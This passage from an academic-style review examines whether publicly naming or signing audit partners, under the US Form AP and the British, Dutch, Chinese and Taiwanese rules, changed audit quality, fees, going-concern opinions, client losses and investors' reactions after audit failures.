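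The most direct test would use firms' internal records to see whether reviewers and new partners challenged fewer judgements after Form AP began in 2017. Researchers rarely see such records, but they can study restatements. In the years before naming, American restatements rose when a new partner took over an audit. That rise should now be smaller if naming has made new partners less willing to expose their predecessors, but also if the predecessors have become more careful. Errors that regulators or whistleblowers uncover could help separate the two explanations. There should be fewer of them if care has improved and more if colleagues have stopped reporting.

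### A model in which firms hold back their best partners

Employers can also use a public register of audit partners to recruit, and Deng, Kim and Ye model the effects in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*. In their model, an audit firm has two partners and two clients, one complex and one simple. Nobody knows the partners' ability for certain, but one has a better reputation than the other. The partners never mistake a sound client for a troubled one, but they sometimes miss trouble, and ability matters more at the complex client.

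The model has two periods. In each, the firm assigns the partners and sets the fees, the partners do the audits, and everyone then learns which clients were in trouble. If a partner missed the trouble, the firm pays damages. A partner who correctly reports trouble at the complex client may get a better job offer before the second period, but only if outsiders know who did the audit. The firm wants to keep its partners, so it has to match the offer.

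Without names, the firm always sends the stronger partner to the complex client, because that minimises the damages it can expect to pay. With names, the same choice gives the stronger partner a chance to impress other employers. The firm may therefore swap the partners in the first period. In simplified form, the swap pays when

chance that a client is in trouble × extra chance of missing it × damages < saving on matching job offers

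The following invented figures show how this works. Each client has a 10% chance of being in trouble.

| | Stronger partner | Weaker partner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of missing trouble at the complex client | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of missing trouble at the simple client | 10% | 15% |
| Chance of an outside offer after auditing the complex client | 4% | 3% |
| Cost to the firm of matching the offer | £540,000 | £320,000 |

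The two chances of missing trouble add up to 35% with the stronger partner at the complex client, and 50% after a swap. Since each client has only a 10% chance of being in trouble, the swap raises the expected number of failures by 0.015. It cuts the expected cost of matching offers from £21,600 to £9,600, a saving of £12,000. The firm therefore gains from the swap only if the damages for a failure are below £800,000.

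When the swap happens, the complex client gets a worse audit and the simple client gets a better one. Overall quality falls, and total fees in the first period rise. The swap works only if the complex client still thinks the weaker partner's audit is worth having, and in the model it has no other firm it could hire. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a client could credibly threaten to leave if switching costs were low and other firms did not have the same incentive.

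They also consider partners who bid for clients themselves and share the fees and damages. When partners are named, both want the complex client, because only that audit can lead to a better job. If damages are low enough, the weaker partner offers the complex client a discount, and the stronger partner has to cut their fee too. The stronger partner still wins the client, so quality does not suffer. In the second period, a partner with a job offer can charge more. Total fees over the two periods are higher than without naming, because the early discount is always smaller than the expected later increase.

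Both results depend on outside employers learning about partners mainly from the public register. Deng and colleagues assume that clients never tell other firms who audited them, but a finance director can recommend a partner privately, and prestigious American firms already recognised able auditors elsewhere without a public record. The more employers can learn privately, the less a naming rule adds to the cost of keeping a good partner. Deng and colleagues also cite a 12.4% turnover rate in 2017 as evidence that auditors change jobs, but that figure covers professional accountants in general, and partners may move much less.

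Lennox and Li cite an estimate that an award of €200–400 million could bring down one of Britain's four largest audit firms. A firm facing claims near that size would be foolish to put a weaker partner on a complex listed company to save on pay. But many failures never lead to a successful lawsuit, so the average cost of a failure could be far lower. Misassignment is most plausible where courts rarely make auditors pay and other employers compete hard for partners.

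Deng and colleagues also assume that partners never shirk or lie, so their model cannot show any benefit from greater care. The possible harm it identifies has to be weighed against any effect that naming partners has on their effort.

Researchers testing for misassignment would need to check whether firms moved their strongest partners away from complex clients once names became public. They would have to rate partners on work done before naming began, because moving a partner away from complex clients also affects that partner's later record. The PCAOB's inspection files might make this possible. Changes should be largest in firms whose managers assign partners centrally.

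In firms where partners win their own clients, fees at complex clients should fall when a new partner arrives and rise again later. Low first-year fees alone would not confirm the model, because audit firms also discount to win clients they expect to keep for years. A better test would compare how fees changed, before and after partners were named, at clients that switched partners but stayed with the same firm.

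## Whether audits improved when partners were named

If partners are careful because they fear losing their personal reputations, audits should improve once the public can see who led them. Researchers found such an improvement in the United Kingdom but not in the Netherlands. In the United States, the results depend on which companies the researchers compared.

### Britain and the Netherlands

In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) compared the first year of partner signatures in Britain with the year before. Abnormal (or discretionary) accruals fell, so less of companies' profit depended on unusual accounting estimates. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, a profit figure that managers may adjust the accounts to reach. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Share prices also followed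 reported profits more closely, as they should if investors trust those profits more. Audit fees rose, which may mean that auditors did more work.

Britain was in a deep recession when partners began to sign, and recessions change profits, accruals and auditors' willingness to give a clean opinion. Carcello and Li therefore compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. The results generally still pointed to better British audits. They estimated that abnormal accruals fell by about 4% of a company's total assets, a figure Cunningham and colleagues quote. That is a large change, since on a similar measure the average American company's discretionary accruals were about 10% of its assets shortly before Form AP. But the comparison with foreign companies is good only if the recession affected company accounts in much the same way everywhere.

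Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, compared British companies in the two years before and the two years after the British change with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had been signing for at least two years. More analysts began to follow the British companies, and the analysts' profit forecasts became more accurate and closer to one another. Liu attributes part of the improvement to better audits. Profits also become easier to forecast as an economy recovers, so this result depends on the four countries having recovered at a similar pace.

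Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, studied the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partners signing. It adopted the requirement before Britain did, so they could use British companies as the comparison group. They found no substantial change on several measures of audit quality, and their calculations suggest that the sample was large enough to detect a meaningful effect.

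Britain and the Netherlands both required partners to sign, so the difference between signing and being named cannot explain the conflicting results. Dutch partners may already have been as careful as they were going to be, or the recession may have caused some of the improvement in Britain. The Dutch result is a good reason not to assume that requiring signatures will improve audits elsewhere the way it seemed to in Britain.

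### The first year of Form AP

In the United States, audit firms must name the partner on Form AP, but the partner doesn't have to sign the audit report personally. An early study by Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and quicker audit reports in the first year of Form AP. It also examined partners' gender, workload, education and social connections. Some of these were related to fees and delays, but none to audit quality.

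Burke and colleagues compared audits under the rule with audits a year earlier, so their estimate of the rule's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed during the year. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison, then checked it against companies that the rule had not affected in the same way. For audit reports signed between 31 January and 29 June 2017, they compared each company with itself a year earlier, using 2,203 to 3,226 companies depending on the measure. They stopped in June because Form AP then began to list other firms that had taken part in the audit, which could have had its own effects.

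Their three main measures of quality worked as follows:

- **Discretionary accruals.** A statistical model predicts a company's normal accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment. The researchers took the part that the model could not explain and subtracted the same figure for a similarly profitable company in the same industry. They ignored whether the result was positive or negative, because managers can push profit either way.
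- **The F-score.** This is the estimated chance that a company has misstated its accounts, divided by the average chance, so a score of 2 means twice the usual risk. Actual restatements would have been better evidence, but on average a company announces one more than two years after the start of the period it corrects.
- **Wrong internal control opinions.** The researchers estimated which tenth of companies were most likely to have serious weaknesses in their controls. They counted an opinion as wrong if the auditor passed one of these companies or found a serious weakness at any other. This is a crude test, since a company can look risky and still have good controls.

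The simple comparison produced lower accruals, lower F-scores and higher fees after naming, though also more wrong internal control opinions. The researchers then looked at companies whose auditors had signed between July 2016 and 30 January 2017, just too early for Form AP. The changes at the two groups, calculated from the study's estimates, were:

| Change from the previous year | Companies under the new rule | Companies that just missed it | Difference |
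|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary accruals, as a share of assets | −0.5 points | −0.5 points | 0.0 |
| F-score | −0.048 | −0.065 | +0.017 |
| Wrong internal control opinions | +1.6 points | +3.5 points | −1.9 points |
| Audit fees | +3.9% | +4.8% | −0.9% |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Fees rose slightly more at companies whose partners were still anonymous, so there is no reason to think naming caused the increase. The same is true of the fall in accruals. Cunningham and colleagues did not study why audits seemed to be improving anyway, but suggested better technology and PCAOB oversight as possible reasons, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2019).

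The second comparison group was large companies whose partners the public could already identify. Some companies introduce the partner at the annual shareholders' meeting and post a recording or transcript online. The researchers searched the websites of the companies in the S&P 1500 share index and found 167 that had done this in 2016. If being identifiable makes partners more careful, Form AP should have had less effect at these companies than at others. Again, there was no significant difference on any of the three measures of quality.

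Fees did rise by 4–5% more at the newly identified partners' clients than at these early disclosers. That would fit the large firms' prediction that worried partners would do unnecessary work. But the increase didn't appear in comparisons with companies that just missed the rule or with a third group, made up of British companies. Company size seems unlikely to explain the difference, although the comparison with early disclosers included only S&P 1500 companies. In the comparison with companies that just missed the rule, fees rose less at companies that many analysts followed, and those tend to be large.

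### The exceptions

Cunningham and colleagues tried six other measures. One was whether profit per share matched analysts' forecast or beat it by no more than a cent, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. Three others were whether the company had written down assets, reported unusual losses or reported unusual gains, all of which involve a lot of judgement. Another was the share of possible future tax savings that the company expected never to use. None of these five changed significantly.

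The last measure was how much faster bad news reached reported profits than good news. Careful auditors make managers record losses promptly, and companies did so more after Form AP than either American comparison group did. This is the study's best evidence that naming helped, but it is only one of nine measures. If the measures were independent and naming had no effect, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test of significance. The result held against both groups, which makes a chance result less likely, but the two comparisons share many newly named partners. Accounting researchers also disagree about whether this measure works.

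The researchers then tested whether naming affected some audits more than others. Discretionary accruals fell more at clients with weak internal controls and at clients more likely to face lawsuits. A partner has most to lose from a failure at such companies, so an effect on care should appear there first. Both results held against both comparison groups. But the study reports about 80 tests of this kind. Nine were significant at the 10% level, and about eight would be expected by chance. The pattern is worth checking in later years, but it isn't safe to rely on yet.

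Evidence from companies that chose to name their partners is harder to interpret. Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, found that disclosure was associated with lower abnormal accruals and a higher chance that the auditor would find serious control weaknesses. Their data came from 2013 to 2016, before Form AP made disclosure mandatory. Companies with better accounts may have been more willing to name their partners, so the better accounts may have led to disclosure rather than resulted from it.

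### Warnings that a company may fail

Most of these measures describe the client's accounts, which managers prepare. A going-concern opinion is the auditor's own decision, and within a year anyone can see whether the company survived. These opinions should therefore be a good place to look for a change in partners' behaviour, but studies of them have found opposite results.

In an early working paper, also called *What's in a Name?*, Abbott, Boland, Buslepp and McCarthy studied 1,984 audits of companies that were losing money or running short of cash and had not received a warning the year before. The share of the four largest firms' clients that received a warning fell from 4.4% to 2.9% after Form AP began, but there was no significant change at other firms. The researchers suggested that smaller firms have so few partners that outsiders could often work out who had led an audit.

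A fall in warnings can mean that partners have become more accurate, because auditors often warn about companies that survive. It can also mean that they have become less cautious, perhaps to avoid upsetting clients. Less cautious partners should miss more bankruptcies, while more accurate ones should miss fewer. Abbott and colleagues found significantly fewer missed bankruptcies and no significant change in false alarms, and concluded that partners were building reputations for accuracy.

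The economy is another possible explanation. American share prices rose by about 12% in 2016 and 22% in 2017, and when fewer companies go bankrupt, auditors have fewer chances to miss a bankruptcy. The numbers were also small. If the 1,322 audits by the largest firms were split about equally between the two years, warnings fell from roughly 29 to 19.

The published version, *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022), reports the reverse. Auditors became more likely to issue going-concern opinions after Form AP, and false alarms also increased. On this evidence, partners became more defensive. That makes sense if they mainly fear being sued, because failing to warn of a bankruptcy is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than a false alarm is. False alarms can still harm companies, since a bank may refuse to lend to a company whose auditor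 doubts it will survive.

The published result should carry more weight than the draft, but a finding that changes direction between versions needs confirmation. The question is also harder to settle because accounting rules changed. For years ending after 15 December 2016, managers have had to assess and disclose doubts about their company's survival, which had previously been the auditor's job. Cunningham and colleagues left going-concern opinions out of their study for this reason. In the working paper, Abbott and colleagues read the companies' disclosures and found that managers and auditors agreed in every case. They found this reassuring, but because of this agreement it is also hard to tell whose judgement had changed.

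### How much one year can show

In the American comparison with early disclosers, the 95% confidence interval for the change in discretionary accruals runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. The British estimate was a fall of about 4%, so Form AP almost certainly reduced discretionary accruals less in its first year than the British signature requirement appeared to.

For all the measures without a significant result, Cunningham and colleagues report that any effect was at most a third of a standard deviation. When failures are rare, an effect of that size could still be a large share of them. About 8% of internal control opinions counted as wrong before the rule. The comparison with companies that just missed the rule is consistent with anything from a fall of six percentage points to a rise of two, so naming could have prevented most of the wrong opinions without producing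 a significant result. The comparison with early disclosers is more precise for this measure, and allows for a fall of only about half a point.

The comparison groups could also hide an effect. A partner may audit one company with a September year-end and another with a December year-end. If the prospect of Form AP made that partner more careful with both, audits would improve in both groups and the comparison would show no effect. Partners who audited the early disclosers may have become more careful too, because a searchable database is easier to use than a recording of a shareholders' meeting. Comparing with British companies avoids both problems, and that comparison showed no significant effect either.

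An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. Deng and colleagues model firms moving strong partners from complex clients to simple ones, and suggest this as a reason why studies of naming disagree. Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that the effect on quality depended on a client's size, but size is only a rough guide to complexity.

Partners had more than a year to prepare between the rule's adoption and its start. If knowing they could be identified was enough to make them work harder, the first audits under Form AP should have been better. The lack of a clear improvement that year is therefore fairly good evidence against a large, immediate effect from naming partners. Partners may have been careful already, as their firms said, or may have doubted that anyone would look them up.

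Other effects take longer to appear. An audit committee can't avoid partners with bad records until the records exist, and partners may not take the threat seriously until they see a colleague lose clients. One year of data provides almost no evidence about these effects, and none about whether a personal signature would have worked.

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of naming from that of other changes, but their results also conflict. In a working paper by Abbott and colleagues, auditors in a simulated market reported more accurately when investors knew the auditors' identities. In another experiment, identifying participants made them feel less committed to the profession and judge write-downs less cautiously.

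*Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) followed American companies for up to three years before and after the rule. Fees were about 8% higher in the three years after naming than in the three years before. But when the researchers used British companies as the comparison group, they found no significant difference in accruals or total fees over one year or three. They also found no significant change in how promptly companies recorded losses, the one measure that had improved in the earlier study.

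The researchers nevertheless concluded that audit quality had generally improved, partly because restatements rose in the first year. They took the rise as a sign that auditors had become more independent and were reporting more errors. This reading is generous, because the study counted the years for which companies had to correct their accounts, and more restatements would normally mean that auditors had missed more errors. The comparison with British companies is a better guide, and it does not support the claim that naming partners improved audits.

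Longer studies also lack a close comparison group, because the companies that just missed Form AP came under it a year later, at their next audit. Researchers have to rely on early disclosers or foreign companies instead, and other rules change in the meantime. For example, the PCAOB expanded the audit report for financial years ending from mid-December 2017. The evidence on errors has improved since the first studies. Most restatements of 2017 accounts should have come to light by now, so researchers no longer need to estimate the risk of misstatement with an F-score.

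## Whom clients and investors blame in China and Taiwan

Chinese and Taiwanese auditors have signed audit reports in their own names since at least the 1990s, so researchers can follow an auditor for years after a failed audit and see whether clients leave. Studies of Form AP's first year could not do this because American partners did not yet have public records.

### Separating reputation from liability

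China has another advantage for researchers. Where investors can sue auditors, a share is worth slightly more if the company's auditor could pay damages. When a scandal cripples an audit firm, shares in its other clients may fall because the firm's reputation has suffered and investors trust the accounts less, or because investors expect less compensation if the accounts turn out to be false.

For many years, Chinese investors could expect almost no compensation from auditors. He, Pittman and Rui (2016), in *Reputational Implications for Partners After a Major Audit Failure*, knew of no successful civil lawsuit against the auditor of a listed Chinese company, and noted that China did not permit class actions. Regulators could still punish auditors, so researchers studying this period can largely rule out fear of lawsuits as an explanation for their results, but not fear of official sanctions.

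Lawsuits are now a greater threat to Chinese auditors. In 2010 the government began moving large audit firms to a form of partnership in which partners have unlimited liability for losses they cause deliberately or through gross negligence. In November 2021, in a class action over false accounts at Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a court in Guangzhou held the audit firm and a partner who had signed the reports jointly liable for about 2.46 billion yuan of investors' losses. The two most detailed Chinese studies of lost clients use data that end in 2009 and 2012, so their results mostly reflect reputation, while results from a study of Chinese auditors today would also reflect the fear of lawsuits.

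Taiwan is less useful than China for separating reputation from liability, because both signing partners in Taiwan face criminal and administrative penalties. But Taiwan's audit market is more like those of Britain and the United States. The largest international firms did about 85% of the audits in one Taiwanese sample, while in China they audited about 26% of listed companies, according to a 2007 estimate.

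### Whether bad work follows the auditor

After an audit fails, investors are right to doubt the auditor's other clients only if the audits of those clients are also worse than average. In *The contagion effect of low-quality audits at the level of individual auditors*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2017) found that auditors in China with a failed audit did poorer work for other clients, both in the same year and in other years. This pattern was weaker among women, auditors with a master's degree and auditors with more experience. The study found little evidence of poorer work by colleagues in the same office.

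Poor audits by the same person could also reflect the kind of client that person gets. Gul, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *The Price Contagion Effects of Financial Reporting Fraud and Reputational Losses*, raised this objection to an early version of the study. A company that wants to bend the rules may look for a lenient auditor, or an audit firm may assign its difficult clients to the same few auditors.

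Chi, Lisic and colleagues (2018), in *Information in Financial Statement Misstatements at the Engagement Partner Level*, tried to reduce this problem with data from the Taiwan Economic Journal. They studied 13,505 company-years from 1996 to 2010 and left out companies that had misstated their accounts in the previous three years. About 1% of the remaining companies misstated their accounts in a given year. The odds were about 75% higher if another client of the same lead partner had done so the year before. The paper's text gives the increase as 13%, which does not match its regression coefficient. Even with odds 75% higher, fewer than one in 50 of these partners' other clients would misstate their accounts in a given year.

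Outsiders learn of a misstatement only when the company corrects it, so a partner's public record lags behind the partner's work. Chi and colleagues also tested restatements that investors could have known about. If another of the partner's clients had announced a restatement in the past two years, the odds of a new misstatement more than doubled. Restatements from the past year alone did not predict new misstatements, so judging a partner this way requires several years of records.

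The audit firm's record seemed to matter less than the partner's, but the comparison is not quite fair. Chi and colleagues recorded only whether any other client of the firm had misstated its accounts the year before, which was true for 79% of the company-years. A firm with hundreds of clients will nearly always have at least one misstatement, so this measure is a poor guide to the firm's quality. When the researchers instead used public restatements over two years, the firm's record had some predictive value, though the evidence was weaker than for the partner's.

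Two other results give the firm a larger role. Misstatements at one client did not predict misstatements at the partner's other clients when the partner had more than 12 years of experience, the average. The link was also much weaker when the concurring partner, who reviews the work, had a clean recent record as a lead partner. This suggests a firm can limit the damage from a weak partner by choosing a good reviewer. Only 6% of the companies had a concurring partner without a clean record, so the second estimate depends on few cases.

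### Whose share prices fall

Investors in China appear to doubt the auditors who signed the false accounts. Gul and colleagues collected 327 announcements between 1999 and 2012 in which regulators punished companies for false accounts. They identified the auditors who had signed the accounts in the years of the fraud, then measured abnormal returns (share price changes minus the movement of the whole market) for companies that had no part in it, from two trading days before each announcement to two days after.

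| Company's link to the fraud | Average abnormal return over five days |
|---|---|
| Same signing auditor | −0.56% |
| Same office of the audit firm, different auditors | −0.12% |
| Same audit firm, different office | −0.08% |
| Same industry, different audit firm | −0.23% |

After allowing for differences between the companies, Gul and colleagues estimated that sharing an individual auditor with the fraudulent company lowered returns by 0.5 percentage points. Sharing an audit office also seemed to lower returns, but not once they accounted for the individual auditor. Earlier researchers who could identify only the office or firm may therefore have mistaken doubts about one auditor for doubts about the whole office or firm.

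A fall of 0.5% is small: shareholders of a company worth 4 billion yuan would lose about 20 million yuan. But the fall is unlikely to come from some other connection between the companies, because it remained when the researchers left out companies in the same province as the fraudulent one, and when they left out members of the same business group.

Investors blamed auditors even when regulators did not punish them. The other clients' shares fell by a similar amount whether or not regulators also punished the auditor, which they did in only 53 of the 327 cases. The falls were larger when the auditor had given the false accounts a clean opinion, when less time had passed since the fraud, and when the auditor came from one of China's ten largest firms. A large firm's reputation evidently did not protect the auditor's other clients. Investors may have expected more of such an auditor and been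 more disappointed.

In Taiwan, doubt spread more widely. Tseng studied three of the largest accounting scandals there in the 2000s. Procomp, which sold computer accessories, had inflated its revenue by billions of Taiwan dollars. Summit, which made educational software, had used false accounts to borrow from banks. Rebar, a large industrial group, suddenly requested restructuring in January 2007, which led to a run on a bank it controlled.

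Tseng measured returns over 11 days around six announcements, with 5,468 observations in total. After allowing for market movements, share prices fell by an average of 2.26% at other clients of the partners involved, 1.68% at all clients of the firms involved, and 1.30% in the whole sample. The difference between the partners' clients and the firms' other clients was not clearly significant, partly because only 105 observations were of the partners' clients.

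The results varied by scandal. After Procomp, the partners' clients lost 3.05% and the firms' clients lost 2.43%. After Rebar, neither group fell significantly over the 11 days. Investors also treated the lead partner and the concurring partner much the same, perhaps because the law holds both responsible. Companies lost about 0.15 percentage points less for each extra year they had been with the same firm. This suggests that a long relationship with a firm reassured investors even after the firm's partners had failed elsewhere.

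The two studies also examined different kinds of event. Most of the Chinese cases were ordinary frauds, while Tseng chose scandals large enough to affect the whole market. A very large failure may make investors doubt the firm's reviewers, or company accounts in general. On some of the dates Tseng studied, regulators also announced penalties for the partners. Shares in a partner's other clients could then fall simply because those companies might need a new auditor.

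### Which auditors lose clients

Gul and colleagues used 11,378 yearly records of Chinese auditors to test whether auditors lose business after a client's fraud is announced. In the year after the announcement, client numbers grew 11.7 percentage points less for auditors who had signed a fraudulent company's accounts than for others. Chinese auditors had between two and three listed clients on average, so this is roughly one fewer client for every three or four auditors who had signed such accounts. These auditors kept fewer existing clients and won fewer new ones. The result held when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between individual auditors.

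They also studied 13,476 company-years to see when companies changed the senior of their two signing auditors, who reviews the work. About 36% did so in an average year, partly because China requires auditors to rotate every five years. The chance of a change was 5.6 percentage points higher if the senior auditor had signed a fraudulent company's accounts, and rotation did not explain the difference. Companies were no more likely to replace the junior auditor, who runs the fieldwork, even though investors had reacted to both auditors' names. Companies and audit firms know who made the decisions, and perhaps they hold the reviewer responsible.

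The sample excludes auditors who stopped signing audits altogether, but including them did not change the result. Regulators had barred only a few from working, so most of the lost business was not an automatic result of a ban.

In Taiwan, Chi and colleagues studied 12,174 company-years. They counted a partner change only if the company stayed with the same audit firm and rotation rules didn't require the change. The odds that a company changed partner were nearly three times as high if another of the old partner's clients had announced a restatement in the past two years, holding the new partner's record constant. Companies also tended to get a new partner with a cleaner record.

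The losses seem to last. For each restatement in the previous three years, partners had about three fewer clients three to five years later. They also had fewer assignments as concurring partner and were more likely to disappear from the records within five years. The clients they kept were larger, had more debt and had less stable cash flows.

The figure of three clients is probably too high, because partners with more clients are more likely to have a restatement and also have more clients to lose. Chi and colleagues controlled for the partner's experience and type of firm, but not for how many clients the partner had at the start. The evidence from individual companies is better because it does not depend on the total.

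Experience did not protect partners from losing clients. Yet when one client of an experienced partner had a misstatement, the partner's other clients were no more likely than usual to have one. This suggests that clients or firms were penalising some partners for an isolated failure. Such penalties may still encourage care, but some of the loss falls on partners whose other work is sound.

Neither Chi and colleagues nor Gul and colleagues could tell who decided to change the partner. The board may have asked for someone else, or the audit firm may have moved the client to another partner to protect its fees. Chi and colleagues tested only companies that stayed with their audit firm, so the firm kept the clients its partners lost. Either explanation would give partners a reason to be careful, but the firm could move clients even if partners' names were never made public.

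A doctoral thesis on China, *Does the Audit Reputation Matter?* (Si, 2017), gives clearer evidence that clients acted. It found that after regulators punished an individual auditor, clients were more likely to dismiss both the auditor and the auditor's firm. An audit firm would not arrange its own dismissal, so clients made at least some of these decisions. Dismissals were more common when the press covered the case, when the client was located near the auditor, and when the client's directors sat on the boards of many other companies, so the spread of news mattered as well as the auditor's identity.

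Si's results also show that a firm can lose business because of one individual's failure. Gul and colleagues found no separate effect on other auditors in the firm, but they studied punishments of companies, and most of those cases involved no formal accusation against an auditor. Clients can overlook such cases more easily than a public penalty against an auditor.

These losses may be smaller or larger elsewhere. A company in China's fragmented market could easily find another audit firm, whereas a large American company has few to choose from and may prefer to change the partner. Chi and colleagues also note that local governments own many listed Chinese companies and that regulators discipline these companies more than markets do, so a Chinese board may replace an auditor to satisfy officials. Taiwan is more like other markets, except that it has ready-made commercial records on partners.

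### When colleagues share the blame

Zhongtianqin was the largest audit firm in China until 2001, when it emerged that one of its main clients, Yinguangxia, had invented much of its profit. Regulators took away the licences of two partners, and the firm collapsed. He, Pittman and Rui compared the Zhongtianqin partners whom regulators had not accused with partners from the rest of China's ten largest audit firms between 1996 and 2009. They left out 2001, when many of the former Zhongtianqin partners were looking for work.

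The remaining partners' market shares fell after the collapse. They were less likely than partners in the comparison group to work for a large or prestigious firm, and they charged lower fees. Share prices also responded less to their clients' reported profits, which suggests investors trusted those profits less. The losses did not clearly fade during the eight years after the scandal. In data extended to 2013, investors' distrust was weaker after 2009, but the rules on partners' liability had changed in the meantime.

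Some of this would have happened without any loss of reputation. When a firm closes, its partners lose colleagues, support staff and clients, while the partners in the comparison group kept their firms. Comparing partners within Zhongtianqin avoids much of this problem, because all of them lost their firm. Those from the branch that had audited Yinguangxia suffered more than those from the other branch. The branches may have differed in other ways, but the closure alone cannot easily explain this result.

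The partners were innocent only in the sense that regulators had not punished them. He, Pittman and Rui point out that the partners may have failed to monitor their colleagues or build proper controls. Clients may also have had no way to tell which partners had known about the problems, so they can blame partners whose own work was sound. Li and colleagues found little sign of poor audits among an auditor's colleagues, but Zhongtianqin's surviving partners still lost business.

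A later Chinese study, *The contagion reputational effects of failed individual audit partners* (Gul, Lim and colleagues, 2023), found that auditors generally did not lose market share when another auditor in their office had a failed audit. They did lose it if they had no track record from which clients could judge their work, or if they had worked on audits with the auditor who failed.

This gives good auditors a reason to want their names made public. After a scandal, a client that might otherwise leave the firm may stay if it can see that its own auditor has a clean record. The protection came from that record, so a newly promoted partner would get little benefit from being named. The Center for Audit Quality's concern about partners with no visible history was reasonable.

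Basu and Shekhar's argument that naming partners weakens their reasons to monitor each other assumes that a named partner's disgrace does not hurt colleagues. At Zhongtianqin it did, even though the partners' names had been public all along, and He, Pittman and Rui conclude that partners have good reason to watch one another. In less dramatic cases, the 2023 study suggests that colleagues with good records have little to fear, but auditors who have worked with the person who failed still lose clients. The incentive to monitor is therefore weaker than if everyone shared the blame equally, but it remains for the people most likely to notice careless work.

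However, an auditor who suspects a colleague could protect themselves by refusing to work with that person instead of reporting the problem. Clients reward auditors who keep their distance from a failed auditor, and avoiding a colleague is easier than arranging an internal investigation.

### Naming auditors before the work begins

In most countries, investors learn the individual auditor's name only after the audit has finished. Since 1 March 2020, the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have required companies to name the signing auditors when they propose an audit firm, before shareholders vote on the appointment. Previously, the announcement named only the firm. It must now also describe the experience of both signing auditors and of the reviewer who checks the quality of the work.

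*The Value of Ex Ante Auditor Disclosure* examines 8,941 of these announcements from 2020 to 2024. Over the day of the announcement and the next trading day, the companies' shares rose by about 0.16–0.17% more than on other days. Announcements between 2010 and 2019 had no significant effect. The researchers then grouped the auditors by information that was increasingly hard to find:

| Information about the auditors | Better auditors | Other auditors | Clear difference? |
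|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience, printed in the announcement | +0.32–0.33% | +0.11–0.13% | Yes |
| No client restatements in the past three years, which investors can look up | +0.18–0.20% | −0.12 to −0.17% (not significant) | In one of two tests |
| Past clients' discretionary accruals, which investors must calculate | +0.18% | +0.18–0.19% | No |

Investors cared about the experience of the senior signing auditor but did not clearly distinguish between more and less experienced junior ones. They also reacted more strongly when the press covered the company or more financial analysts followed it.

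The average rise in share prices is harder to interpret than the differences between auditors. If investors were only learning who would lead each audit, good news about some companies should roughly balance bad news about others. The researchers suggest that prices rose because the information reduced uncertainty. But a revised securities law, which made it easier for audit firms to enter the market, also came into force in March 2020. The researchers point out that investors had known about the law since December 2019, and that a general effect of the law would not explain the stronger reaction to experienced auditors. This is a fair reply about the differences between auditors, but it does not fully explain the average rise.

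Investors' weak response to restatements is the important result for deterrence. They reacted much more to the years of experience printed on the Chinese form. Regulators in other countries could copy that form and add a list of recent restatements. But shareholders in China rarely vote down a proposed audit firm, because a few large shareholders control most companies, so even a well-informed small investor can do little except sell.

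### Missed bankruptcies and false alarms

Restatements and frauds clearly reflect badly on an auditor. Going-concern opinions are more complicated because an auditor can err either by failing to warn of a bankruptcy or by warning of one that doesn't happen.

Chang, Choy and Duh (2020), in *The Effect of Audit Report Failures on Audit Partner Reputation*, studied missed bankruptcies and false alarms at Taiwanese public companies between 1998 and 2016. Partners who missed a bankruptcy were more likely to lose other clients, and their market share fell. The researchers found no such losses for partners who raised a false alarm.

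Suppose a partner cares only about the personal cost of each error. Let b be the chance that the company will go bankrupt, M the partner's loss from missing a bankruptcy and F the loss from a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of b × M, and giving a warning has an expected cost of (1 − b) × F. The partner should therefore warn when

b > F / (F + M)

If missing a bankruptcy would cost the partner NT$9 million and a false alarm NT$1 million (invented figures), the partner would warn whenever the chance of bankruptcy is above 10%. If clients also punished false alarms, raising the cost of one to NT$3 million, the partner would warn only above 25%. A company with a 15% chance of failing would get a warning in the first case and a clean report in the second. A partner gains more by warning too often when the penalty for false alarms is smaller.

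Some difference between the penalties makes sense. Investors may lose everything in a bankruptcy that the auditor did not foresee, while a company that survives a false alarm may only have to pay more for its loans. A false alarm may also not be a mistake. A warning is reasonable when a company has a 40% chance of failing, though most such companies will survive. It is therefore fair for clients to ignore a single false alarm, but a long series of them would be stronger evidence about the partner's judgement.

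Taiwanese partners do not issue a warning about every troubled company. In Chi and colleagues' sample of companies that might have changed partner, only about 2% of company-years had a going-concern opinion, though 21% had a loss. Something other than the reaction of their other clients must hold partners back, most likely pressure from the troubled company, whose managers can argue with the partner or threaten to leave before the report comes out. A study of completed reports misses any warnings that partners drop under this pressure.

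The Taiwanese result also does not show whether clients are reacting to the partner's reputation or to expected punishment. A missed bankruptcy is more likely than a false alarm to lead to an official investigation, and other clients may leave because they expect this to take up the partner's time or end in the loss of a licence. Even so, the result fits Abbott and colleagues' published finding that American auditors gave more going-concern opinions, and more false alarms, after Form AP. If clients elsewhere react as they do in Taiwan, a public record that includes missed bankruptcies but not false alarms will make partners more cautious without making them more accurate.

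## How investors, clients and firms treat partners in the United States after a failure

Since Form AP made American partners' names public in 2017, researchers have studied whether investors and companies use them to judge audits.

### What investors do with a partner's name

In *Audit Partner Disclosure*, Lambert, Luippold and Stefaniak (2018) tested the idea in an experiment with 225 people who had traded shares or bonds, none of whom held a CPA licence. Each participant read about five fictional technology companies and chose one as a long-term investment. US Technologies had better figures than the other four on every measure. Wired States had just restated its accounts. All participants could see that the same firm had audited both companies, but only some saw that the same partner had led both audits.

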